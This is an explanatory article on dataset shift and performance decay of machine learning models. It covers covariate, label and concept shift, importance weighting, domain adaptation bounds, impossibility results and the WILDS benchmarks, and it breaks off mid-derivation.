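# Dataset shift and the performance decay of machine learning models in deployment

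## What dataset shift is, and its three main kinds

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a machine learning model and the data it is applied to in use. A model learns from examples that each pair an input, x, with a correct answer, or label, y. For instance, x might be a patient's blood values and y the diagnosis, or x might be an email and y whether it is spam. Training adjusts the model until its answers agree with most of the labels, and people then use it on inputs whose labels nobody knows yet. When dataset shift occurs, some inputs, labels or pairings of the two are more common in use than they were in the training and test data.

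The term goes back to 2009, when Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues published *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the first collection of work on the subject. Its preface gives the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to build, by which time the spam has changed.

### What a held-out test measures

Developers usually check a model with a held-out test. They split their labelled data at random, train the model on one part and count its mistakes on the other. The justification is statistical. Suppose that every case, input and label together, is an independent draw from one joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination. Let the loss L(y, f(x)) be 1 when the model f answers wrongly and 0 when it answers rightly. The quantity of interest is the risk,

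R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) P(x, y) dx dy,

which is the probability of a mistake on a fresh draw from P. Nobody can compute it exactly, because nobody has the whole of P. The average loss on n test cases estimates it, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far off the estimate is likely to be: the chance of missing R(f) by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 test cases, the chance of being more than two percentage points out is below one in a thousand.

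MLweb's online tutorial *Estimating the risk with a test sample* explains that this guarantee requires test cases that are independent of everything that went into the training, including the choice of the model's settings. A Google blog post makes the same point about prediction contests, in which teams submit repeatedly and see their scores on the same hidden data. The score stops being a fair estimate once those data influence the model.

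The guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality also applies only to P. The people who rely on the model care about the same integral with P replaced by Q(x, y), the distribution in use. The test predicts performance in use if Q equals P. Otherwise, the two values may still be close, but the inequality gives no reason to expect it, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of performance under P.

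Dataset shift is easy to overlook when a dataset is split at random into training and test sets, because both sets share the same peculiarities. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. Researchers call a test on data like the training data in-distribution, and a test on data that differ from them out-of-distribution. The company had run only in-distribution tests. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that accuracies do not replicate from one dataset to another even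 when the two are similar, although the ranking of models largely does.

Training has the same limitation as testing. The standard method, empirical risk minimization, searches for the model with the lowest average error on the training data. That average weights each type of input by how often it occurs in the data, so a model can do badly on rare inputs with almost no effect on its average error.

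### Three ways for the distribution to change

If Q may differ from P in any way whatever, P is no guide to it. *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. Imagine that the pictures stay exactly as they were, but that every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nobody who saw only the pictures could notice, and the classifier would now be wrong wherever it had been right. Any useful theory therefore has to assume that something stays fixed, and the usual candidates come from the two ways of factorizing a joint distribution:

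P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

Here P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each answer for a given input. P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(x|y) is how often each input occurs among cases with a given answer.

The joint distribution of inputs x and labels y can always be factored as either P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y). In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) choose between the two according to whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. They use P(x)P(y|x) for credit card fraud, an X→Y problem, because the card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. For medical diagnosis, a Y→X problem, the natural form is P(y)P(x|y), because the disease produces the symptoms. Each of the three main kinds of shift is a change in one factor while the other stays the same.

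| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Type of problem | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs | The probability of each answer given the input | X→Y | Population drift |
| Label shift | The frequency of the answers | The inputs typical of each answer | Y→X | Prior probability shift, target shift, prior shift, global drift |
| Concept shift | The relation between input and answer | The mix of inputs (X→Y) or the frequency of the answers (Y→X) | Both | Concept drift, class definition change, functional relation change |

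For covariate shift, take a classifier of cats and dogs that learned from photographs and now receives cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so the correct answer for any given picture is what it always was, but the pictures are of a sort that the model has never seen. (A strict reader of the causal scheme could object that the animal causes the picture. The textbook files the case under covariate shift all the same.)

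Covariate shift can do harm even though the best possible answer to an input depends only on P(y|x), which has not changed. The preface by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues notes that covariate shift is no problem for a model that has P(y|x) right. Real models only approximate P(y|x), mainly where training data were plentiful, so their flaws matter more when inputs move to regions where data were sparse. Even a model without flaws can have a higher average error if more of the new cases are ambiguous. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate the harm with two classes centred on −1.5 and 1.5. The second class moves to 0.5, which also moves the best boundary between them. That boundary cannot move while P(y|x) stays fixed, so their example includes some concept shift.

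Label shift can occur in the diagnosis of influenza. The disease produces much the same symptoms in January as in July, but far more of the people who cough in January have it. A model trained on data from one month will misjudge the probability of influenza in the other, even if it has learned the symptoms correctly.

Soft drink names are an everyday example of concept shift. The same drink has different names in different parts of the United States, so a model that learned the name used in one region gives the wrong one elsewhere. Concept shift also happens over time, as with job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider concept shift the hardest of the three kinds. It is hard because part of what the model learned is now false, and finding out which part requires new labels.

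The three kinds are less distinct than they appear in the table. By Bayes' rule, a change in P(y) alone also changes P(y|x), so label shift, like concept shift, changes the probability of each answer for a given input. In label shift, however, the whole change comes from how often each answer occurs. When the input fully determines the answer, the same change can be both label shift and covariate shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) gives the example of a handwritten-digit classifier trained on all ten digits and then used only on zeros and ones. The frequency of the labels and the mix of inputs have both changed, but a handwritten 1 still looks like a 1 and still means 1.

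Writers use the terms for dataset shift inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that one paper, co-written by a member of their own team, defined covariate shift as a change in P(y|x), which most writers hold constant. In their closing summary, they mistakenly describe label shift as holding P(y|x) constant, whereas their formal definition holds P(x|y) constant. Many writers also use "concept drift" for dataset shift in general.

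Both factors can change at once. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such cases were rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies some of these cases, in which the density ratio (how many times more common a case is in use than in training) is the product of a function of x and a function of y. Every shift of this form amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, but unlabelled inputs from use are not enough to determine how much of each has occurred without further assumptions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) reports a similar result for the pure cases. Under its assumptions, label shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from the data alone, so someone who knows how the data arise has to judge which has occurred.

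### One test at two prevalences

How much a shift hurts depends on the measure of performance, and label shift shows this with simple arithmetic. Take a medical test with a sensitivity of 90% (it gives an alarm for 90% of the ill) and a specificity of 90% (it stays silent for 90% of the healthy). Its developers tried it in a clinic where 20% of patients had the disease. It then goes into general screening, where 2% do. The ill and the healthy look to the test just as they did before, so sensitivity and specificity do not move. For every 1,000 people:

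| | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people with an alarm | 180 of 200 | 18 of 20 |
| Healthy people with an alarm | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 180 of 260, about 69% | 18 of 116, about 16% |
| Share of all-clears that are correct | 720 of 740, about 97% | 882 of 884, about 99.8% |

Someone monitoring accuracy would see no change, but five in six alarms are now false, up from fewer than one in three. An all-clear is slightly more reliable than before. Declaring everybody healthy would be right 80% of the time in the clinic and 98% of the time in screening, so the test is more accurate than that in the clinic but less accurate in screening.

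Accuracy stays the same here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. In general, it is the average of the two, weighted by the shares of ill and healthy people. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the same shift would raise accuracy from 92% to almost 95%, while the share of alarms that are correct would fall from 80% to about 25%. A report that shift lowered a model's performance by some number of points therefore means little unless it names the metric.

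Two other measures recur in this literature. The first is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve), which applies to the many models that give each case a score. It is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC compares cases drawn separately from each class, it does not depend on how common the classes are, so pure label shift leaves it unchanged. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list ROC curve analysis among the approaches meant to be robust to a change in class frequencies, but add that this claim has caused some controversy.

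A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the cases given a 30% chance of disease turn out to have it. The AUROC does not measure calibration. Halving all of a calibrated model's probabilities leaves the ranking of cases, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but makes the probabilities badly wrong. Label shift has much the same effect. In the clinic an alarm meant a 69% chance of disease, and a model that still gives 69% in screening overstates the chance more than fourfold. González and colleagues point out that calibration always refers to a particular dataset, and that a model cannot in general be well calibrated for two datasets with different class frequencies.

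This arithmetic assumes that P(x|y) stays the same. González and colleagues concede that this is hard to ensure or verify in practice. The assumption may fail in medicine, because screening tends to find the disease earlier and in milder forms, which a test may miss more often. Sensitivity then falls as well, and the shift is no longer pure label shift.

### Where shift comes from

Moreno-Torres and colleagues identify two main causes of dataset shift and distinguish them from the shifts they produce. One is biased sampling, where the training data never matched the setting in which the model would be used. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives a first-hand account of a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy men of the same age were hard to recruit, so it took blood from university students. The two groups were easy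 to tell apart because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else unrelated to the disease. The researchers it consulted warned that even a near-perfect classifier trained on these samples would be no use on real patients, and the startup lost the money it had spent.

The effect of biased sampling depends on how cases get into the training data. If every case has the same chance of being included, there is no shift. If the chance depends only on the input, covariate shift can follow. For example, a lender learns who repays only from the applicants it accepted, and it accepted them based on their application forms. If the chance depends only on the label, label shift can follow. This can happen with an image collection that has exactly 1,000 pictures for each of 1,000 categories, because the categories are not equally common in the photographs people take. If the chance depends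 on both the input and the label, any of the three kinds of shift may appear. This was true of the startup's data, because healthy men and ill men entered it by different routes and at different ages.

The other cause is that the world changes, or the model is used in a different part of it. A model trained on satellite images of one region in summer may be applied to different terrain in another region, or to snow in the same one. In spam filtering and fraud detection, some people study what the model catches and change their behaviour to get past it, which can cause any kind of shift. The model's own decisions can have a similar effect. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a hypothetical lender whose model has found that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender acts on this, applicants find out and all wear Oxfords, so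 their shoes no longer predict repayment.

Changes over time can be sudden, gradual or recurring. In 2017 Twitter suddenly doubled the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters, and models that classified opinions in tweets had to handle longer texts from then on. A traffic camera's pictures change gradually, losing quality as the lens wears. Shopping habits recur with the seasons, so a recommendation system trained on December's data will keep suggesting Santa hats in January, but what it learned will be useful again the following winter. When change is gradual, testing a model on the most recent data gives a fair estimate of how it will perform next month. Such a test can't anticipate a sudden change, and a test on data from one season doesn't measure how well a model performs in the others.

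Performance decay is a fall in a fixed model's performance over time after training. Shift over time is the usual explanation, but neither is a reliable sign of the other. The medical test above went through a large shift with no loss of accuracy, while a small change in the inputs can seriously reduce performance if it involves cases the model handles poorly.

### Familiar groups in new proportions, and new groups

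Shifts can also be classified by how they affect the groups the data come from, such as hospitals, regions or types of customer. In subpopulation shift, every group seen in use was also in the training data, but the proportions have changed. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) writes this as a change of weights in a mixture, in which the training distribution is Σ αₖ pₖ(x, y) over the groups and the distribution in use is Σ βₖ pₖ(x, y), with the same pₖ. Suppose a model that judges whether a product review is favourable gets 95% of book reviews and 70% of electronics reviews right. If nine reviews in ten are of books, its accuracy is 92.5%. If electronics reviews then become as common as book reviews, accuracy drops to 82.5%, although the model is as good on each kind of review as before. Someone who had recorded the two accuracies separately could have predicted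 this drop.

Domain generalization is the harder task of working on groups that were absent from training, such as a new hospital with its own scanners and patients. Reweighting the accuracy on known groups can't give the accuracy on a new one, because that was never measured. WILDS, a suite of benchmark datasets, also separates new groups from changes in the mix of known ones. This division cuts across the three kinds of shift, since a new hospital may differ in its patients, rate of disease and diagnostic habits all at once.

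### A changed world and a changed model

Everything so far concerns a fixed model f that meets new data. Performance can also change because someone has changed f, for example when a developer retrains the model, an operator lowers an alarm threshold, or a company replaces the model behind an online service but keeps the old name. The user sees the same decline in performance, but this is not dataset shift, and gathering newer data to study changes in the world would not reveal the cause. The distinction depends on what one counts as the model. If a hospital's database starts to record weight in pounds instead of kilograms, the patients and the model's code stay the same, but the model receives different inputs, so this is a shift for the model.

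Retesting the system on a stored copy of the original test set helps to show whether the system or its incoming data has changed. If its score on these old cases differs by more than any randomness in its answers can explain, the system has changed. If the score has not changed beyond that but results in use have fallen, the cause is the data the system now receives.

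## Theory: what can be known about accuracy on changed data

After a model is released, inputs usually arrive immediately, but the correct labels arrive late or never. The developers then have labelled cases from the old distribution, P, and unlabelled inputs from the distribution in use, Q. They want to know the risk of their model f under Q, R_Q(f), and the old labels help estimate it only if some part of P is unchanged in Q. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) point out in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* that each assumption about what is unchanged may require its own correction. Covariate shift and label shift are two such assumptions, and the calculation is short under either.

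### Covariate shift: weighting the old cases

Under covariate shift Q(y|x) equals P(y|x), so the joint distribution in use is P(y|x)Q(x). Multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives

R_Q(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) P(y|x) Q(x) dx dy = ∫ w(x) L(y, f(x)) P(x, y) dx dy, with w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

The last integral is an average over P, the distribution the labelled cases come from. We can therefore estimate the risk in use by multiplying the loss on each old test case by its density ratio w(x) and averaging the results, a method called importance weighting.

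Suppose a model gets 5% of the cases in group A wrong and 20% of those in group B. Group A made up 80% of the test data and group B 20%, but in deployment group A makes up 30% of the cases and group B 70%. The distribution of inputs within each group has not changed.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Mistakes | 40 | 40 | 80 (8%) |
| Weight | 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 | 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 | |
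| Weighted mistakes | 15 | 140 | 155 (15.5%) |

The weighting finds the new error rate, almost double the old one, without a single new label.

It does so at a cost in precision, because 140 of the 155 weighted mistakes now come from only 200 cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, extend Hoeffding's inequality to weighted averages of this kind. The chance of missing the true value by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²/V), where V is the sum, over the groups, of the squared share in use divided by the share in the test data. In the example V = 0.3²/0.8 + 0.7²/0.2 ≈ 2.56. The 1,000 labelled cases therefore carry the guarantee of about 390 cases from use, and 390 is their effective sample size. (The inequality ignores the error rates themselves. The ordinary standard error is 2.0 percentage points, against 1.1 for 1,000 fresh cases,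 and on that reckoning the old cases are worth nearer 330.)

Larger changes reduce the effective sample size much more. If group B had made up 1% of the test data and came to make up half the cases in use, V would be about 25, and 1,000 test cases would be equivalent to about 40. If group B had been absent from the test data, its weight would be undefined because the denominator would be zero. *Environment and Distribution Shift* states the condition that every input that can occur in use must have had some chance of occurring in the training data. Data from a new hospital with its own scanners may well violate this condition, and importance weighting then cannot help, however many old cases there are.

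Real inputs rarely fall into two groups of known size, so the weights have to be estimated. The textbook suggests pooling equal numbers of old inputs and inputs from use, then training a logistic regression (a simple classifier that outputs probabilities) to distinguish them. The classifier's odds that an input comes from use are an estimate of w(x). In the example, the pool would hold 30 group A cases from use for every 80 from the old data, giving odds of 0.375. The textbook also suggests capping the weights at some constant, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it. With a cap of 2, the 15.5% in the example would become 9.5%.

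The same weights can be used in training. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed when they help. If the model is too simple for the true relation, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, the best fit depends on where the inputs lie, and the density ratio is the optimal weight in large samples. If the model can express the true relation, unweighted training is optimal in large samples. In moderate samples, the best weights lie between uniform weights and the density ratio, and Shimodaira chooses them by estimating the expected loss. The weights are still needed in testing, because an unweighted average over the old cases would miss any rise in the share of ambiguous ones.

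### Label shift: working back from the alarms

Under label shift a fixed model responds to each type of case as it did before. Take the medical test from the previous section again, with sensitivity s and specificity t. In a population with prevalence π, its alarm rate is

a = sπ + (1 − t)(1 − π), and therefore π = (a − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1).

If sensitivity (s) and specificity (t) are both 90%, an alarm rate of 11.6% implies a prevalence (π) of (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 2%. This calculation requires no diagnoses. The accuracy and the share of alarms that are correct then follow from s, t and π.

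A model with k possible answers gives k equations of this kind. Let c_ij be the fraction of all old test cases in which the correct answer was j and the model's answer was i; these fractions form the confusion matrix C. Let μ_i be the share of cases in use to which the model answers i, and let w_j be the ratio Q(y=j)/P(y=j). Then μ_i = Σⱼ c_ij w_j, and inverting the matrix gives the ratios, w = C⁻¹μ. For the medical test, which came from a clinic with 20% prevalence, the equations are

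0.18 w₁ + 0.08 w₀ = 0.116 and 0.02 w₁ + 0.72 w₀ = 0.884,

with the solution w₁ = 0.1 and w₀ = 1.225. The ill are a tenth as common as they were in the clinic, and the healthy are 1.225 times as common. (*Environment and Distribution Shift* slips here. It defines the cells as fractions of all predictions, as above, but then reads the solution as the new frequencies of the answers. To get frequencies one must first divide each column of C by its total.) The method works if the model was reasonably accurate to begin with, if no new category has appeared in use, and if label shift really is what has happened. The textbook calls the last of these the strongest assumption.

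The ratios also correct the model's probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from case-control studies, in which researchers choose the proportions of patients and healthy people. A classifier trained on such data outputs the wrong probabilities for the real population. By Bayes' rule, one multiplies the probability of each answer by its ratio w and rescales the results to add up to 1. For an alarm, multiplying the clinic's 0.69 by 0.1 and 0.31 by 1.225 and rescaling gives 16%, the true figure for screening.

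With 1,000 people screened, chance alone gives the estimated prevalence a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is large when the true prevalence is 2%. Screening more people would reduce this error, but it would not correct for a failure of the assumption. If healthy people set off slightly more false alarms in screening than in the clinic, so that specificity is 88% instead of 90%, the alarm rate is 13.6% and the formula gives a prevalence of 4.5%, more than twice the true value. This mistake can't be detected from the alarms alone, because any alarm rate between 10% and 90% is consistent with some prevalence.

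### Two worlds with the same data

Concept shift allows no correction of this kind. Suppose a model chooses between two possible answers and has an error rate of 8% on the old data, and the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones. In one scenario, the correct answers are unchanged and the model is still wrong 8% of the time. In another, every correct answer has flipped, as with the cats and dogs in the previous section, and the model is wrong 92% of the time. Any method that estimates the error rate from the old labelled cases and the new inputs receives data with the same distribution in both scenarios, so its estimates also have the same distribution. An estimate of 8% would be 84 percentage points too low in the second scenario. An estimate of 50% has the smallest worst-case error, because it is off by 42 points in both. This is true of any such method, however sophisticated,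 and adding more unlabelled inputs would not help.

The same problem arises in less strange worlds, such as two in which groups A and B have their new proportions. In the first, the error rate in group B is still 20%. In the second, some of the correct answers in that group have changed, and its error rate is 40%. Overall error is 15.5% in the first world and 29.5% in the second, so any estimate made without new labels is off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them. About a hundred randomly chosen cases from deployment, with their correct answers, would usually be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

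Maia Polo and colleagues measure shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over cases in use, of the logarithm of how many times more common the case is in use than in the old data. They split the divergence between the two joint distributions exactly into a part for the inputs and a part for the answers given the inputs. Unlabelled data can reveal only the first part. For the medical test, with the alarm as the only input, the move from clinic to screening has a total divergence of 0.153 (in natural logarithms), of which 0.064 comes from the change in the alarm rate and 0.089 from the change in what an alarm means. So more than half of this shift cannot be detected without labels or an assumption, and Maia Polo and colleagues use labelled cases from both populations in their tests for the type of shift. The label shift correction could work without labels only because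 it assumes that both parts depend on one unknown number, the prevalence. The practical estimators that work without labels, covered later with the experiments on repair, need a similar assumption linking the two parts.

### A bound on the error in use

Covariate shift and label shift each hold one factor of the joint distribution exactly fixed, and in practice neither factor is likely to be exactly fixed. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues therefore looked for a guarantee that makes no such assumption and gets worse gradually as the two distributions move apart. They consider models with two possible answers, drawn from some class H, such as all linear classifiers on a given vocabulary. For every model f in H,

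R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½d(P, Q) + λ.

R_P(f) is the error on the old distribution, which an ordinary test estimates.

The distance d(P, Q) depends only on inputs. Any two models in H disagree at some rate on old inputs and at some rate on new inputs from deployment. The distance is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of models in H. One can estimate it from unlabelled data, again by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The usual statistical distance, which takes the largest gap in probability over all possible sets of inputs, would also give a valid bound, but nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions.

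The last term, λ, is the lowest total R_P(h) + R_Q(h) that any model h in H achieves. It stands in for the assumption about labels. If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both settings, so training on the old data alone is unlikely to produce a model that does well on the new data.

The proof compares f with that best compromise, h*. Whenever f is wrong in use, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in use. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most ½d(P, Q) higher than their rate of disagreement on old data. They can disagree on old data only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

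The bound is correct but seldom informative about a particular model. In the example with groups A and B, two models that differ exactly on group B disagree on 20% of old inputs and 70% of new ones, so half the distance is 50%. If f is itself the best compromise in its class, λ is 8% + 15.5% = 23.5%. The bound on f's error on new data is then 8% + 50% + 23.5% = 81.5%, while the true error is 15.5%. The bound has to cover the worst pair of models in the class, and f may be very different from both. If the class is flexible enough to separate all old inputs from all new ones, half the distance is 100%. The bound is then at least 100%, which no model's error can exceed.

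Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge this in their own experiment, in which linear classifiers judged whether Amazon reviews were favourable. They trained on reviews of one type of product and tested on reviews of clothing. When the old data were book or DVD reviews, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. Even that was an underestimate, because their method gives a lower limit on the distance, while the bound needs an upper limit, which is computationally infeasible to find for linear classifiers. They also left out λ because they judged it negligible for this task. Estimating λ generally requires labels from deployment, and they note that anyone with enough of those would not need to adapt an old classifier.

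Estimating the distance from a finite sample adds the term 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) to the bound, where m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, v is the VC dimension of the class (a measure of its capacity), and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The classifiers in the experiment had v = 1,601, and there were between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each type. With 5,000 reviews of each type and δ = 5%, the term is almost 10, so the bound is uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take roughly 400 million reviews of each type.

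The theory did better as a guide to what matters. Models made more mistakes on clothing reviews when their training data had a greater estimated distance from those reviews. A version of the bound for mixtures of old and new labelled data also predicted fairly well how much weight each should have. For a distance term of 0.715, it implies that once a developer has about 3,130 labelled cases from deployment, the best weight for the old data is zero, however much old data there is.

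### Assumptions that are not enough

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, ruled out much of the hope of finding a better bound. They examined three conditions, namely that the old and new inputs are close in the sense of d(P, Q), that λ is small, and that covariate shift holds. The first two together are enough for successful learning, as the bound implies, but covariate shift with only one of them is not. In that case, for any learning method and any sample sizes, there is a problem that meets both conditions and on which the method, with probability at least one half, produces a model that is wrong at least half the time.

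The proof again constructs two worlds, but this time both satisfy covariate shift. The inputs are finely spaced points on a line. The old data fall only on the odd-numbered points, where the correct answer is always no, and the inputs in deployment fall only on the even-numbered points. Any stretch of the line holds about as many odd points as even ones, so models that cut the line at a single place can barely distinguish the two sets of inputs. But no point occurs in both sets, so covariate shift holds both in the world where the answer on the even points is always no and in the world where it is always yes. Without new labels, no amount of data can show which world is the real one.

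This is consistent with importance weighting, which is exact under covariate shift when the weights are finite. An even point has no chance of occurring in the old data, so its weight is infinite. Giving the even points a tiny probability in the old data makes the weights finite but enormous, and the effective sample size is then close to zero. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that real problems are often like this, since the possible emails or photographs far outnumber any sample and the same one is unlikely to appear in both the old and new data. The covariate shift assumption is then compatible with any observed labels, and it helps only when combined with another assumption, such as that similar inputs have similar labels.

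They also show how badly weighting can go wrong in training. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, and the model is a single cut-off that answers yes below it and no above it. In the old data, the correct answer is yes up to 0.7, no from 0.7 to 0.9, and yes again from 0.9 to 1. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which gives an error of 10%. In use, all the inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. Weighted training counts only the old cases in that range, so it moves the cut-off to 1 and the model answers yes to everything. If the correct answer in that range is still yes, weighting cuts the error in use from 100% to zero. If it has become no, weighting raises the error from zero to 100%. The second case is concept shift, which weighting is not claimed to handle. But the old labelled data and the new inputs are the same in both cases, so the developer needs some other source of information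 to know which one applies.

Another popular strategy is to transform the inputs until the old and new ones have the same distribution, which makes the distance term zero. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives a simple counterexample in which the transformed inputs match and the error on old data is small, but the model still fails in use. Label shift alone can cause this kind of failure. If the transformed inputs match exactly, the model must raise alarms equally often on old and new data. A model that is perfect in a clinic where 20% of patients are ill will therefore also raise an alarm for 20% of people in screening. If only 2% of the people screened are ill, at least 18% of the model's answers there must be wrong. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) accepts that guarantees are impossible without further assumptions,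 but argues that well-chosen assumptions can support meaningful guarantees.

All these negative results assume that the developer has no labels from deployment. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that the situation can be drastically different with even some labelled cases, but that this needs more study. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of cases a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, almost all of those cases can be unlabelled inputs from deployment, and the learner needs no more labelled cases than in ordinary learning.

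### From the worst case to the average

In the impossibility theorems, an adversary chooses the labels after seeing the method, which is a severe standard. Recent work has tried to loosen the theory in different ways. Under Tasche's factorizable joint shift (2026), introduced in the previous section, the mix of inputs and the frequency of the answers can change together. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Dong and Liu, 2025) keeps covariate shift but removes the adversary. It puts a probability distribution over the possible situations, each made up of an old input distribution, a new one and a true classifier, and judges a learner by its average error in use. Dong and Liu can therefore characterize the best possible learner exactly.

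Dong and Liu also define a measure of a problem's difficulty. Once a learner has seen the old labelled cases and the new inputs, some candidates for the true classifier remain plausible. The measure is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty, of the answers these candidates give to inputs from use. Dong and Liu prove that it sets a lower limit on the error of any learner. In the example of the odd and even points, if both labellings of the even points were equally probable at the start, they remain so after any amount of data. The entropy is then one bit per input, the maximum for two answers, and no learner can do better than chance on average. If experience with similar problems made one labelling far more probable than the other, the entropy would be low and a learner could do well. That experience has to enter through the starting probabilities, and the old labelled cases and new inputs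 cannot show whether those probabilities were right for the points that occur only in use.

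## Benchmark suites of real-world shifts

The impossibility theorems show that a change in the data can worsen a model's performance almost without limit, but they do not show how much real changes worsen it. Benchmark suites are one way to measure this. A suite is a collection of labelled datasets, each with a fixed split into training data and test data from a different setting, such as another hospital, country or year. Anyone can train a model on the training data, score it on the test data and compare the result with other people's.

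Until about 2020, most suites relied on artificial shifts. Researchers added noise to photographs, changed the colour of handwritten digits, or trained a model on cartoons and tested it on photos. Success on such tests does not reliably carry over to other shifts. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note that a model can withstand corrupted images and still fail on a different dataset. They also note that one method made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images. They therefore built the *WILDS* suite from shifts that occur in practice.

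### The ten datasets of WILDS

Every case in WILDS has a label for its domain, meaning the camera, hospital, country or other group it belongs to. Koh and colleagues worked with specialists from each field to choose datasets where the shift caused a large drop in performance, the test resembled a real use of the model, and improvement was possible. To make improvement possible, they took training data from several domains and gave developers the domain labels. The results below are for standard training, with image and text models common at the time.

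| Task | What differs in the test | Measure | In-distribution comparison | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in camera-trap photos | New cameras | Macro F1 | Training cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumour tissue in microscope slides | A new hospital | Accuracy | Training hospitals | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Genetic treatment of cells, from images | New experimental batches | Accuracy | Test batches, with some of their data in training | 39.8% | 29.9% |
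| Biochemical activity of molecules | New molecular structures | Average precision | Random split of all data | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Wheat heads in photos of fields | New countries | Accuracy, averaged over imaging sessions | Test countries, with some of their data in training | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Toxicity of online comments | Nothing new; score for the worst group | Accuracy or worst rate | Average over all comments | 92.2% | 56.0% |
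| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | Test years, with some of their data in training | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Household wealth from satellite images | New countries | Correlation with surveys | Test countries, with some of their data in training | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Star rating from the text of Amazon reviews | New reviewers; score for the 10th percentile | Accuracy | Average over reviewers | 71.9% | 53.8% |
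| Completion of Python code | New code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | Training repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Macro F1 averages the F1 score over the 182 species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Average precision measures how well a model ranks positive cases ahead of the rest and suits tasks where positives are rare.

The tumour data come from 50 slides of lymph nodes, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, which Koh and colleagues cut into about 450,000 small patches. Developers train a model on patches from three hospitals, tune it on a fourth and test it on the fifth. Each hospital contributes as many tumour patches as normal ones, so the test involves no label shift. The patches differ between hospitals mainly because the laboratories stain their slides differently.

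### Separating shift from harder test data

A model may score lower at the new hospital because the slides there are harder, rather than because it was trained elsewhere. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which grows more densely in some regions than in others. Densely packed heads are hard to tell apart, even for a model trained in such a region.

Write f_P for a model trained on the old distribution P and f_Q for one trained on the same amount of data from the new distribution Q. The rise in error that a naive comparison finds then has two parts:

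R_Q(f_P) − R_P(f_P) = [R_Q(f_P) − R_Q(f_Q)] + [R_Q(f_Q) − R_P(f_P)].

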